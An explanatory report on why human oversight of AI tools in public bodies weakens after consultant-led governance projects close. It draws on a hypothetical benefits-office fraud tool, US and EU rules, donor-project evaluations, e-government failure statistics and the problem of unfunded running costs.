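# How oversight of AI in public bodies decays after consultant-led governance projects end

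## What human oversight of AI in a public body consists of, and what consultants hand over

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to rank benefit claims, read medical scans and pick out tax returns for audit. Human oversight is the work people do to keep these systems from causing harm. They watch what a system produces, look for faults, and correct or stop it when something goes wrong. Many public bodies lack the skills to set this work up, so they often bring in an external implementer, meaning a consultancy, contractor, NGO or donor team that sets up or runs a function for a limited time. The AI system usually stays in use after the contract ends and the external implementer leaves.

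No known study has tracked whether AI oversight still works one, two or five years after the consultants leave. Researchers have spent decades studying similar departures in e-government, in information technology for poorer countries and in donor programmes that train civil servants. Most conclusions about what happens to AI oversight after consultants leave are inferences from those older cases.

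Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. Because oversight is deliberate, someone has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and by that standard an oversight policy has no value until it helps someone prevent or reduce harm.

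### A benefits office with a fraud tool

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month and has two investigators, who can look into 300 of them. An AI tool scores each claim for likelihood of fraud, and the investigators work down the list from the top. They find fraud in about 60 of the 300. Then the office redesigns its claim form and moves the field for monthly rent. The tool now receives a blank for every private tenant, and a blank happens to raise the score. Private tenants move up the list, the office holds up their payments while it investigates them, and the number of frauds found drops to 25.

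The tool is faulty, although it has not crashed and nobody has tampered with it. The office's oversight capacity is its ability to notice that something is wrong, understand why, and correct the tool or stop using it.

Oversight depends first on people, who need time as well as skill. Two investigators with 300 claims a month have roughly an hour for each. That is enough to check one household's papers, but it leaves no time to ask why the list has filled up with private tenants. The claims may not even look strange when seen one at a time. Gaube and colleagues would call the investigator's power to override a single score real-time oversight. They distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which somebody watches results across many cases and has the system recalibrated or redesigned, and from compliance oversight, in which somebody enforces legal and contractual obligations. The broken rent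 field is the kind of fault that systemic oversight is meant to catch, and an office that has only investigators will probably miss it.

Noticing a problem is of little use without the authority to act on it. An investigator must be free to put a badly scored claim aside, and a named manager must be able to switch the tool off, even though the office will then have to choose claims by hand for a few weeks. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of human control.

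The office also needs access to the tool's logs and input data, the only places where the blanks are visible. If the supplier holds the logs, the office needs a right to see them. It also needs records of past decisions and their outcomes, because it cannot recognise the fall from 60 frauds to 25 as a warning unless someone recorded the 60. Investigators open only the claims at the top of the list, so unless they also check some claims at random, the office learns nothing about fraud in the claims that the tool ranks low.

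Salaries, storage, repeat training and the supplier's fee for fixing the rent field are running costs, which the public body pays every year to keep a function going after the budget of the project that built it has run out.

Weakness at one stage of oversight undoes strength at the others. Suppose, for illustration, that the office has an 80% chance of noticing a fault, an 80% chance of finding the cause of a fault it has noticed, and an 80% chance of correcting a fault it understands. It then corrects about half of all faults (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If a reorganisation takes away the manager's power to stop the tool and the chance of correcting an understood fault drops to 20%, the office corrects 13% of faults, even though its staff notice as many as before.

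### From contract to closure

The project described next is also an illustration, since contracts differ. Most of its deliverables are documents that US federal agencies must produce under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued it.

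The benefits office signs a nine-month contract that lists the deliverables and ties each payment to the acceptance of one of them. In the first two months, the consultants interview every unit and compile a register of the AI systems in use. OMB requires agencies to update this register at least once a year.

Next comes the impact assessment for the fraud tool. OMB requires it to cover:

- the tool's purpose and expected benefit
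- the quality of the data and the model
- possible effects on privacy and civil rights
- a schedule for reassessment
- the costs
- the findings of an independent reviewer
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

Consultants can draft most of this, but they cannot supply the last two items. The reviewer must work within the agency and must not have helped develop the system, and only an accountable agency official can accept the risk.

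In the middle months the consultants write the policy on who may overrule a score, who may stop the tool, and how a claimant can appeal. They test the tool, if necessary by sending it sample claims and observing the scores, which OMB allows when an agency cannot access the underlying model. They build a dashboard that shows the frauds found each month and the kinds of household on the list. Then they train the investigators and managers. In the ninth month they hand the function over to the office's own staff, with a closing report that marks every deliverable as complete.

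These things are useful. With that dashboard, an attentive analyst could spot the rent fault within a month or two. Consultants can write the analyst's job description, but only the office's leadership, or whoever funds the office, can create the post and pay for it in the third year. Similarly, a policy may name the manager who can stop the tool, but the manager's superiors still decide whether using that power will harm the manager's career.

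Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, argues that governance boards and risk frameworks in US agencies cannot function without staff who understand both the technology and the agency's mission. The problem extends beyond the United States. The OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* reports that governments often adopt AI piecemeal, without governance arrangements robust enough to secure its long-term impact.

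### What a closing report can and cannot establish

A closing report can easily fail to distinguish between whether a document exists, whether staff carry out the task it describes, and whether they would catch and correct a fault. In the benefits office, these three differ as follows.

| Deliverable | The document exists | Staff carry out the task | Staff would catch and correct the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
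| Dashboard | A web page displays frauds found per month | An analyst opens it every month and files a note | The analyst sees the fall from 60 to 25 and traces it to the new form |
| Stop procedure | A signed page names the manager who may switch off the tool | The manager holds a monthly review | The manager switches the tool off soon after hearing about the rent field |
| Impact assessment | A signed file sits in the archive | Staff revise it when the claim form changes | The revision prompts someone to test the rent field before the new form goes live |
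| Training | The office holds an attendance list | New investigators take the course before their first case | An investigator doubts a high score, sets it aside and reports it |

In practice, people confuse the first of these facts with the others. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies the EU's rule on competent overseers. It was writing for small companies, but the mistake isn't limited to them. NASA offers a public example. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that after a federal deadline in April 2026, a NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact AI system had the proper guardrails in place. NASA's own inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress and the independent review as not completed.

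From outside, it is harder to tell whether someone who carries out a task would also catch a fault. A manager can hold the review and sign the minutes every month without ever questioning a score. This is more likely because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it (automation bias). Attendance records and minutes therefore do not show whether staff would catch a fault. The most direct evidence is a real fault that the staff dealt with, or a harmless one planted to see whether they would.

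Decay is the loss of this ability to catch and correct faults. An office's oversight has decayed if nobody there would still spot the broken rent field, even if its documents are perfect and its meetings are punctual. An outdated policy is only a paperwork problem as long as the analyst would still spot the fault.

The words "any longer" matter because some offices never had the ability. During a project, consultants often do the overseeing in place of staff. This capacity substitution improves results without improving the body's own ability. Suppose someone plants ten faults in the benefits office in the eighth month, while a consultant is reading the dashboard, and the office catches seven. In a similar test a month after the consultants leave, it catches three. Two years later it catches one. The drop from seven to three reflects capacity the office never had, so only the drop from three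 to one is decay. An evaluator who compares the closing report with the office's performance two years later will count the whole drop as decay, and may prescribe refresher courses for people who never learned the job.

Oversight capacity also depends on the system in use. If the supplier replaces the model behind the fraud tool, the same staff with the same skills may miss faults in the new model that they would have caught in the old one.

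### Duties that last as long as the system

A governance project has an end date, but the legal duties it helps a public body meet, in the United States and the European Union, apply for as long as the body uses the system.

M-25-21 covers federal executive agencies, not benefits offices run by states or counties. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI used to detect fraud against government services is high-impact when its output is such a basis, although an official can argue in writing that a particular tool is not. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact systems: test the system before deployment, complete the impact assessment, monitor for adverse effects, train the operators, provide human oversight with a fail-safe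 where practicable, offer human review and appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and FedScoop found that several were not ready. An agency must safely discontinue a system that does not comply, unless its Chief AI Officer, who is in charge of its AI governance, has waived the practice in question.

Much of this work recurs. Training must be periodic and specific to the system. Monitoring must be able to detect changes in the AI after deployment, and changes in its data or surroundings, which would include a new claim form. The Chief AI Officer must recertify each waiver every year, and agencies must publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036. Langevin notes that the memorandum's 2024 predecessor required continuous monitoring, whereas M-25-21 leaves the frequency and depth of reassessment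 to the agency. An office could therefore let a monthly check become a yearly one and perhaps still comply.

The EU's AI Act divides the work between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. The benefits office is a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

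Article 26, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces as amended in July 2026, sets out the deployer's duties. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. A year after the handover, an office that keeps logs for only six months will have none from the time of the handover to compare with current ones. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and to update the assessment when the facts change.

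Whether a fraud-ranking tool counts as high-risk is less certain in the EU than in the US. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the high-risk class includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also include a tool that assesses and prioritises applications for income support. A tool that only picks claims for investigation is harder to classify, and much depends on its intended purpose and how the office uses the scores. Keeping a human in the loop does not take a system out of the class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the guidelines will not be binding even in their final form. Given this uncertainty, a cautious office would treat its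 tool as high-risk.

None of these EU duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation also softened a duty already in force, so that deployers must now support the development of their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

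Providers and deployers have even longer, until 2 August 2030, to comply for a public authority's high-risk system that is in service before the rules start to apply and whose design does not change significantly afterwards. Suppose the benefits office already uses its tool and ends its governance project in December 2026. Its staff may then run the oversight on their own for more than three and a half years before the EU duties apply to the office.

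## How much survives after external implementers leave

Nobody has measured how well a small office keeps up AI oversight routines designed by outsiders over a period as long as three and a half years. Aid donors have sometimes checked other kinds of project through ex-post evaluations, in which an evaluator returns a year or more after a project has closed to find out what still works. In the largest set of these evaluations described below, about half the projects still brought benefits. Writers often quote a failure rate of up to 85% for government software, but that figure does not measure survival.

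### What a rating at closure can miss

Most donor projects end with a final evaluation, which rates what the project achieved and often estimates whether the benefits will last. The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, has its evaluators rate this from "likely" to "unlikely" according to how serious the risks look. Evaluators make this forecast before the local staff have spent even a month running things without the project team.

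Devpolicy's *Were donors serious about the sustainability of benefits from projects?* (2025) covers 114 donor-supported education projects in Indonesia since 1971, which cost about A$9 billion. Its author, Robert Cannon, used the donors' own reports, which he considers potentially biased but the only comprehensive evidence available. The donors called 82% of the projects successful and judged 59% likely to have lasting benefits. They went back to only 23 projects, of which 12 (52%) had lasting benefits.

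The similarity between the 59% and the 52% doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate, because the 59% describes all the projects and the 52% only the few that somebody revisited. Testing the forecasts would require comparing each revisited project's forecast with what later happened to it. If half of the "likely" projects and half of the "unlikely" ones lasted, the overall figure would still be near 52% even though the forecasts were useless.

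The Global Environment Facility tried to compare projects' sustainability ratings at closure with their later outcomes. In 2019 it reported, from an analysis covering 53 projects, that 84% of those it had rated sustainable at closure also had satisfactory outcomes afterwards. Outside reviewers then looked for the evidence behind the analysis and found adequate information in only about 4% of the reports.

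A Tufts University study, *Sustaining Development* (Rogers and Coates, 2015), has much better evidence. It followed 12 food-aid projects in Bolivia, Honduras, India and Kenya past their closing dates. The US aid agency, USAID, funded both the projects and the study. The researchers held interviews and group discussions around the time of exit, and again one and two years later. Two to three years after exit, they repeated each project's final household survey to compare the results statistically.

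Some gains held, some grew and some shrank, and the size of a project's results at closure did not predict which would happen. Fugle (2016) describes two of the projects in *USAID's ex-post evaluations identified programs that really worked*. At closure, Project A brought in $720 per farmer and Project B $521. Two years later, Project A's figure had fallen to $358 and Project B's had risen to $889, so a donor using the closure figures to choose a model to copy would have picked the wrong project.

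Rogers and Coates describe one way this can happen. Some project teams helped farmers market their crops right up to the end of the project, which pushed incomes as high as possible for the final survey. The farmers had little experience of arranging transport or bargaining with buyers themselves, so they seem to have found it harder to keep selling after the team left. This is capacity substitution, and it looks like success in a final survey. As with the planted faults in the benefits office, an evaluator who wants to isolate decay needs a second baseline, taken soon after the outsiders leave.

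Even a well-timed comparison can mislead if outside conditions change between measurements. Drought in Kenya hurt harvests during the Tufts study, and a fall in the world price of coffee threatened incomes in Honduras. The researchers had no randomly assigned comparison groups to show what happened to similar farmers outside the projects. If those farmers also lost half their income, Project A's decline would reflect the harvest or the market rather than the project.

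### What evaluators found when they went back

In 2017 Valuing Voices, a group that promotes evaluation after closure, reviewed eight ex-post evaluations from around the world. In five of them, results had fallen by between 20% and 100%, in some cases within two years of exit. Two projects had lasted as their designers had assumed, and one had partly exceeded its results at closure. The group presented the eight as illustrations, so five in eight is not an estimate of how often projects decline. The range is more informative because it includes both modest decline and total loss.

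The Asian Development Bank's 2010 figure was somewhat more hopeful. The bank reported early evidence that as many as 40% of new activities end within the first few years after outside funding stops. It had examined fewer than 14 of 491 projects in the field.

How much survives seems to depend a good deal on what kind of organisation takes over. USAID's *Ex-Post Evaluation* covers six water and sanitation projects that had closed three to ten years before evaluators returned. The organisations that supplied water had largely kept what they gained from help with business planning and financial management. Better metering and electronic governance tools had also brought long-term improvements in how they managed money and recovered costs. Rural community committees did worse. They failed to secure water services for the long term, whatever training they had received, and learning to open bank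 accounts and keep transparent books did not bring in enough money for repairs. This is mildly encouraging for AI oversight, since a benefits office has more in common with an established water supplier than with a village committee.

The closest thing to oversight in these studies is the testing of drinking water. Rogers and Coates followed projects in Bolivia and Honduras that had provided piped water and trained local committees to run it. After the projects ended, the water kept flowing because households valued it and paid fees that covered the costs, but the committees did not continue testing its quality. The project teams had stressed the importance of testing but had arranged it themselves until the end, so the committees had never organised it.

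An evaluator who checked only whether the taps ran would have judged the project a success. Households notice at once when a tap runs dry, but they can't easily tell when nobody has tested the water. Similarly, a fraud-detection tool produces a ranked list every morning whether or not anyone is checking the list for faults.

Another check in the same study, growth monitoring, depended on what people received for taking part. It involves regularly weighing and measuring young children so that health workers can spot those who are not growing properly. In Kenya and Honduras, attendance fell significantly after the projects stopped giving out food. Attendance held up better in Bolivia, where the government had begun paying cash transfers with conditions attached. These are only two activities, but they suggest that checks on services survive less often than the services themselves.

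### Where the 85% failure rate comes from

The best-known figure on government technology comes largely from Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester. *Information Technology, Government and Development* (Heeks, 1998), the report of a November 1998 workshop, offers a "guesstimate" that up to 80% of public-sector IT applications fail in some way. The summary of Heeks's own talk in the same report puts it at "quite possibly at least 80%". The figure was never precise, since the report gives 80% as a maximum in one place and a minimum in another.

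The workshop report also identifies sustainability failure, the kind that matters most here. A system works for a while, but people then abandon it, for example because the donor, the consultants or the manager who championed it have moved on.

In 2003 Heeks divided e-government projects in developing countries into three groups and estimated the size of each. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) quotes these estimates. The examples in the table come from Heeks (2003), in *eGovernment in Africa*, which uses the same groups.

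| Outcome | Meaning | Estimated share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total failure | The system never went into use, or people abandoned it immediately | 35% | A municipal land-licensing system in Southern Africa that threatened powerful groups who profited from licensing |
| Partial failure | The project missed major goals or had serious unwanted effects | 50% | Touch-screen kiosks in rural South Africa, popular at first, then disused and removed within a year |
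| Success | Most of the groups involved met their main goals without serious unwanted effects | 15% | An intranet for Johannesburg's metropolitan council |

Total and partial failures together make up 85%, but that figure was already in circulation. *Understanding e-government project trajectories from an actor-network perspective* (Heeks and Stanforth, 2007) attributes it to a 2000 work by Symonds and gives a range of published estimates from 60% to 85%.

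The evidence for these estimates is thin. In *eGovernment in Africa*, Heeks writes that the lack of evidence is the greatest barrier to estimating the shares, and that even aid donors rarely seem to produce reports. The article lists a few small studies. His own survey covered eleven projects, of which two were total failures, nine were partial failures and none succeeded. Another study found that personnel systems in three African governments all missed their stated objectives. He concludes that the evidence is not strong but all points towards high failure rates. His working paper from the same year, *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (Heeks, 2003), is mainly about causes. It attributes failure to the gap between what designers assume about an organisation and how it really works, and explains how to reduce the risk.

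Others repeated the 85% figure without its caveats, so their readers had little reason to suspect that it began as a rough guess. In *Organizational Adaptation to Sustain Information Technology* (2012), Nurdin, Stockdale and Scheepers wrote that "data shows" about 85% of e-government implementations have failed, and attributed to Heeks the view that most of these were sustainability failures. In *The Pursuit of Sustainable ICT4D* (2020), a study of three public-sector systems in Timor-Leste, da Silva and Fernandez wrote that studies had reported failure rates of up to 85%.

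Even if the estimates are exactly right, we can't work out from the 85% how many systems survive. Of every 100 projects, 35 never got going and 65 worked at least to some extent. The share of working systems that were later abandoned could be anywhere from zero to 77% (50 out of 65), depending on how many of the 50 partial failures were systems that people used for a while and then dropped. Heeks also counts a system as a partial failure if it is still running but has disappointed people. One of his examples is a computerised accounts and personnel system at Ghana's Volta River Authority, which pleased most managers in the finance department but left some junior staff bitter and alienated.

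An evaluation's findings can also depend on when it takes place. Nurdin and colleagues retell the case of a project in Tamil Nadu, India, that opened 39 village kiosks from November 2001. Some of them let villagers apply for birth certificates and pensions without travelling to a government office. The service ran well for a year under a committed local manager, but he lost his post in December 2002 and the project closed in February 2003. An evaluator who visited in November 2002 would have reported a success, but four months later would have found the project closed. Later evaluations can also be more favourable. *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales*, from the University of Manchester's Development Informatics Group, calls the £12.4 billion IT programme of Britain's National Health Service a partial failure, but allows that people might judge it a success three, five or ten years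 later.

### The World Bank's record

The World Bank's results cover far more projects and look better. According to da Silva and Fernandez, the Bank surveyed around 1,300 projects it had approved between 2003 and 2010. Among the technology projects that supported government services to the public, fewer than 60% had achieved or were on course to achieve their intended results, and 70% were delayed or cancelled. That implies a failure rate a little above 40%, about half of Heeks's.

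Much of the gap may come from definitions. The Bank asked whether projects met their own goals, while Heeks also counted serious side effects and later abandonment. The Bank's figure includes projects that evaluators merely expected to succeed, so it is partly another forecast. A stricter definition gives a much lower success rate. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites a survey in which only 13% of IT projects across the public and private sectors succeeded, where success meant finishing on time, to specification and to cost. That definition ignores how long a system stays in use, so a project that met all three conditions would count as a success even if the system was abandoned the following spring.

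Moussa and Schware surveyed World Bank-funded public-sector technology projects in Africa in 1992. According to Heeks's summary of their findings, almost all the projects were partial failures, often because people abandoned systems that had worked at first. The more ambitious and complex projects were the most likely to fail.

Financial management information systems (FMIS) are a useful comparison for AI oversight because they do some oversight themselves, recording what a government spends and blocking payments that break budget rules. Citing earlier work, Da Silva and Fernandez give a failure rate of about 80% for these systems. They expect only a few of those the Bank financed to outlast donor support.

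The Bank's own study does not settle whether they are right. *Financial Management Information Systems* (Dener, Watkins and Dorotinsky, 2011) reviewed 87 projects in 51 countries, of which 55 had closed. It relied on project documents, completion reports, ratings by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, and interviews with project leaders and specialists. A completion report can establish that a treasury received a working system, but not that the system still blocks improper payments five years later.

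Some FMIS projects also fail before a system is in place. Heeks and Stanforth followed one in Sri Lanka, where consultants recommended a packaged system costing $40 million at the start and $2 million a year after that. The departments that would have run it felt little ownership and would not lend full-time staff, and the plan collapsed in 2001. By then, a simpler accounting system from the 1990s was in use at more than 2,000 government sites. The failed plan reflects a bad proposal rather than a bad handover, so it should not be counted among the systems that did not last.

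The portfolio has grown a great deal since 2011. According to the World Bank's *Financial Management Information Systems (FMIS)*, a summary updated in July 2026, the Bank has financed 171 such projects in 87 countries and completed 146 of them. The FMIS components alone cost about $1.26 billion. The summary does not include the number of systems still in use. By studying the completed projects, some of them decades old, the Bank could probably learn more about how government controls hold up over time than all the studies above have shown.

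### What range the figures support

Evaluators do not revisit a random sample of projects. In the Devpolicy review, the Asian Development Bank went back to 41% of its projects, Japan to 29%, the World Bank to 9% and Australia to 4%. The Asian Development Bank accounts for 11 of the 23 revisited projects, so its portfolio heavily influences the result. For its six water evaluations, USAID preferred countries where its staff were about to plan new programmes. Rogers and Coates worked in countries where projects had already paid attention to exit. Most of the 55 projects that the same US programme was running worldwide in 2009 had described their plans for lasting results only briefly and in general terms, so the projects Rogers and Coates studied at Tufts may have lasted better than the typical one.

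Nobody revisited 91 of the 114 Indonesian projects, so the true share with lasting benefits could be anywhere from 11% (12 of 114), if all 91 failed, to 90% (103 of 114), if all 91 lasted. Both extremes are far-fetched, but even if the donors had chosen their 23 projects at random, chance alone would leave a range from about a third to 70%.

A reasonable estimate is that between a third and two-thirds of donor projects still deliver substantial benefits a few years after closure. That range includes the 52% from Indonesia, the three of eight projects that held up in the Valuing Voices review, and the 60% or more implied by the Asian Development Bank's estimate. The range is based on a few small, hand-picked samples, and a large random sample could overturn it.

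The figures for e-government support a weaker conclusion. Somewhere between 40% and 85% of projects disappoint, depending mostly on how disappointment is defined, and nobody knows what share of the systems that once worked are no longer used.

No one can yet chart how much survives from the first year after implementers leave to the fifth. Rogers and Coates stopped at three years, and the USAID water evaluations looked at different projects after three to ten years. Rogers and Coates recommended that USAID follow some projects for as long as five or ten years after exit, which could provide the missing data.

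These figures describe services, incomes or software, and none measures whether a public body can still catch a fault. A range of one-third to two-thirds is probably optimistic for AI oversight, because the water committees stopped testing while the water kept running. Legal duties might help oversight last longer than water testing did, but none of these studies tested that. A manager planning for the third year after handover would be unwise to assume better than even odds that the oversight still works.

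## Running costs and staff posts after the project budget closes

A public body can lose a function when nobody budgets for its running costs, even if its staff know how to perform it. Development economists have written about this "recurrent cost problem" since the 1970s. They worked mostly on roads, clinics and schools in poorer countries, so their findings apply to AI oversight only by inference.

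### How the money runs out

The benefits office could lose its oversight without anyone deciding to end it. The consultants' contract runs from January to September. The project budget pays their fees, a year's licence for the dashboard, and a year's salary for an analyst to read it. In May the office sends the finance department its budget request for the following year. The request leaves out the dashboard and the analyst because the project budget still covers them. The consultants finish in September with every deliverable complete. At the end of December the licence and the analyst's contract both expire, and the new budget has no money for either. The manager can take the money from another part of the office or wait a year for the next budget. If the manager waits, the oversight stops, and by the next budget the analyst has another job.

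*Integration of Recurrent and Capital "Development" Budgets* (Sarraf, 2005) describes the same problem on a larger scale, with finished hospitals that have no money for medical staff, schools that have none for teachers or books, and roads that have none for maintenance. Many developing countries keep one budget for yearly expenses and another for development projects, often under different ministries, so the ministry that approves a hospital may never have to find the nurses' wages. Donors traditionally preferred to pay for investment, which reinforced the split because governments wanted a separate budget to attract their money. Some ministries also charged ordinary expenses to the development budget, and any post funded that way ends when the project does.

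CABRI, a network of African budget officials, warns in *Strong co-ordinative capabilities needed to strengthen the link* that governments focus on capital spending over three years at most and pay less attention to detailed operating costs after that.

Richer countries have a milder version of the problem. According to Sarraf, European governments merged their separate budgets after the Second World War, and the United States never adopted a separate capital budget, mainly for fear of favouring "bricks and mortar". But accounts still distinguish capital from current spending. The OECD's *Public investment* classes IT systems as capital assets and the cost of running and maintaining them as current spending, so an office may get money for a new system and still have to argue separately for its upkeep.

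Finance ministries have long known how to keep running costs from coming as a surprise. A World Bank paper, *Recurrent expenditure requirements of capital projects* (2002), offers guidance on estimating future running costs when a ministry submits its budget. PEFA, a programme that scores how well governments manage public money, gives its top mark in *Dimension 11.3. Investment project costing* only where a government projects the whole life-cycle cost of its major investments. A nine-month consultancy is probably too small to count as major, so even a careful finance ministry may never ask what the oversight will cost in its third year.

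### The ratio of running costs to investment

Peter Heller, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), expressed the burden of running costs as a ratio, r, which is the yearly running cost a project requires divided by the initial investment. A project that costs 2 million and has an r of 0.2 needs 0.4 million a year, so its total running costs equal the initial investment after five years. In general, this takes 1/r years.

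*Public Investment, Public Finance, and Growth* (Adam and Bevan, 2014) reports that Heller's estimates range from 1% to 72%, and are low for economic infrastructure and high for social infrastructure. It also quotes Fay and Yepes's figures for the minimum maintenance that various networks need. The table adds the ratio implied by the Sri Lankan budget-system plan that collapsed in 2001.

| Investment | r | Years until running costs equal the investment |
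|---|---|---|
| Lowest of Heller's estimates | 1% | 100 |
| Electricity generation, railways and roads (minimum maintenance only) | 2% | 50 |
| Water and sanitation (minimum maintenance only) | 3% | 33 |
| Budget system proposed for Sri Lanka | 5% | 20 |
| Telephone networks (minimum maintenance only) | 8% | 12.5 |
| The 2 million example | 20% | 5 |
| Highest of Heller's estimates | 72% | 1.4 |

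There is no known estimate of r for AI oversight. Its value is probably closer to a clinic's than to a road's, because a governance project buys few lasting assets and nearly all the later spending is on staff time.

The effect of a funding shortfall depends on which running costs go unpaid. In Adam and Bevan's economic model, a cut in operating money reduces what a facility produces, but output recovers when the money returns. A cut in maintenance makes the facility wear out faster, and that loss is permanent. Adam and Bevan assume that the rate of wear doubles, from 5% to 10% a year, if maintenance stops altogether, though they know of no measurements and call their assumptions speculative. AI oversight has both kinds of cost. If the analyst's post stands empty for a year, the office misses that year's faults but can start looking again when it hires someone. If it also stops paying for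 log storage, it permanently loses that year's logs.

Neglected upkeep often leads to a new project. Adam and Bevan point to the continual "rehabilitation" projects among the World Bank's loans, and cite a Bank estimate that about 30% of a typical African country's infrastructure assets need such work. This can look reasonable, because if annual running costs are a fifth of the project's cost (an r of 0.2), buying the project again every five years costs as much as running it continuously. A manager who can get project money but not running money might well hire consultants again. The office would then pay the full price for oversight that works in perhaps one or two years out of five.

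### Why a government may choose not to pay

Projects can lose running costs through an accidentally missed budget deadline, but governments also withhold the money deliberately. Bogut (1988), in *Foreign Aid and Meeting Project-Related Recurrent Costs in Less Developed Countries*, looked at seven West African and Sahelian countries whose governments put civil service wages, social insurance and debt payments first because they considered them politically imperative. Projects competed for what was left. Bogut argues that because a government can move revenue between uses, a project without running money is one the government has ranked below something else. Adam and Bevan observe that governments tend to cut operations and maintenance first when money is tight.

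In *The underfinancing of recurrent development costs* (1979), Heller gave five explanations for the underfunding of running costs, which Over summarises in *On the Care and Feeding of a Gift Horse* (1983). Two concern mistaken rules for deciding what to spend on a project once it is running. The third is that donors and governments had been slow to notice how much running money the newly popular social projects required. The other two are that the basic functions of the state had a prior claim on the money in some countries, and that leaders in others were unwilling to raise enough tax.

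Over argues that withholding the money can be sensible, though it is commonly assumed to be a mistake. In his model, a donor pays for a project's equipment and can't take it back. The government then divides a fixed yearly sum between the project and everything else, and spends on the project only until a little more money would do as much good elsewhere. If the donor has designed too large a project, the government reaches that point well before it has covered the planned running costs. Over suspects that donors tend to design projects that are too large. He cites Judith Tendler, a former economist at the US aid agency, who wrote that donor staff built their careers on giving out money, and that large projects took less staff time per dollar.

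In the model, the effect of a bigger gift on the government's contribution to running costs depends on how easily the donated equipment can replace yearly inputs (σ, the elasticity of substitution) and how responsive the government's demand for the project's output is (λ, the elasticity of demand). A bigger gift raises the government's contribution if λ is larger than σ and lowers it if σ is larger.

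If the benefits office's director believes that a good dashboard can do most of an analyst's job (a high σ) and wants only as much oversight as the law requires (a low λ), then the better the dashboard the consultants build, the less the director will spend on an analyst to read it. This is a hypothesis, because Over was writing about aid projects in general and did not test it on AI oversight. It suggests that consultants who impress the director with their software may be weakening the case for the analyst's post.

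### Laos, the Maldives and Sri Lanka

*Officials Development Aid and the Sustainable Development of E-Government* (Phommilath, Wu and Zhang, 2024) used interviews and observation to compare aid-funded e-government services in Laos that lasted with ones that did not. It reports that projects there delivered what they had promised, but their services could not continue once the projects ended.

Laos's dependence on outside partners may make such endings more likely. Laos reported to the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) that the World Bank, the UN and regional partners had provided funding, technical expertise and infrastructure for its digital services. A ministry that relies on the same partner for money, skills and servers can lose all three at once.

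The Asian Development Bank (ADB) evaluated its own information technology project in the Maldives, the first of its kind. Its report, *Information Technology Development Project*, concludes that a project is more likely to last if the government contributes enough money for both investment and operation. It links poor sustainability in such projects to weak financial and business plans, and to a lack of trained staff, ownership and support from public leaders. The OPEC Fund's *Information Technology Development Project* page puts the total cost at about $12 million. At the Sri Lankan ratio of 5%, a system of that size would need $0.6 million a year, and at 20% it would need $2.4 million. ADB does not rank the causes, so its evaluation does not show how many failures more money would have prevented.

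*Achieving Sustainability of e-Government Projects in Developing Nations* (Dias, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2014) shows that money is only part of the explanation. It covers four Sri Lankan systems, two of which were complete but unused. One was an asset management system for a state organisation with more than 1.3 million customers. The organisation bought it from a foreign supplier in 2001, found that many of its modules did not fit, and could not afford the supplier's charges for changing them. Staff continued to do most of the work by hand. The other system let rural patients consult specialists remotely. It had funding and modern technology, but patients did not take it up.

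The two systems still in use had grown out of requests from the employees who needed them. One served the motor traffic department, which had automated its work in stages from 1998. The other, a police fingerprint system, had started only in 2014, the year of the study, so it was too new to show whether it would last. Dias and colleagues attribute the successes to user involvement and gradual introduction. This is a reason to doubt that a budget line will be enough to sustain AI oversight, since an office could pay for the dashboard's licence every year and still have no staff who want to use it.

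### Posts and the people in them

Staff are the largest running cost for most oversight work. If a share d of staff leaves each year, a trained person is still in place after t years with probability (1 − d)^t. If d is 20%, that probability is 0.8³, or 51%, after three years, so a function that depends on one trained person has a 49% chance of losing that person in that time. If five people have the training and leave independently of one another, the chance that all five have gone by then is 0.49⁵, or about 3%.

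Actual turnover looks lower, but at least one of the published rates leaves out transfers between departments, which also take analysts away from the fraud tool. Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics* reports a rate of 6.9% for the UK civil service in the 2026 figures, a five-year low. Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls* gives 7.5% for 2023-24 and about 8.9% for the year before. The 7.5% counts only officials who left government, and internal transfers reached a record high in 2023-24.

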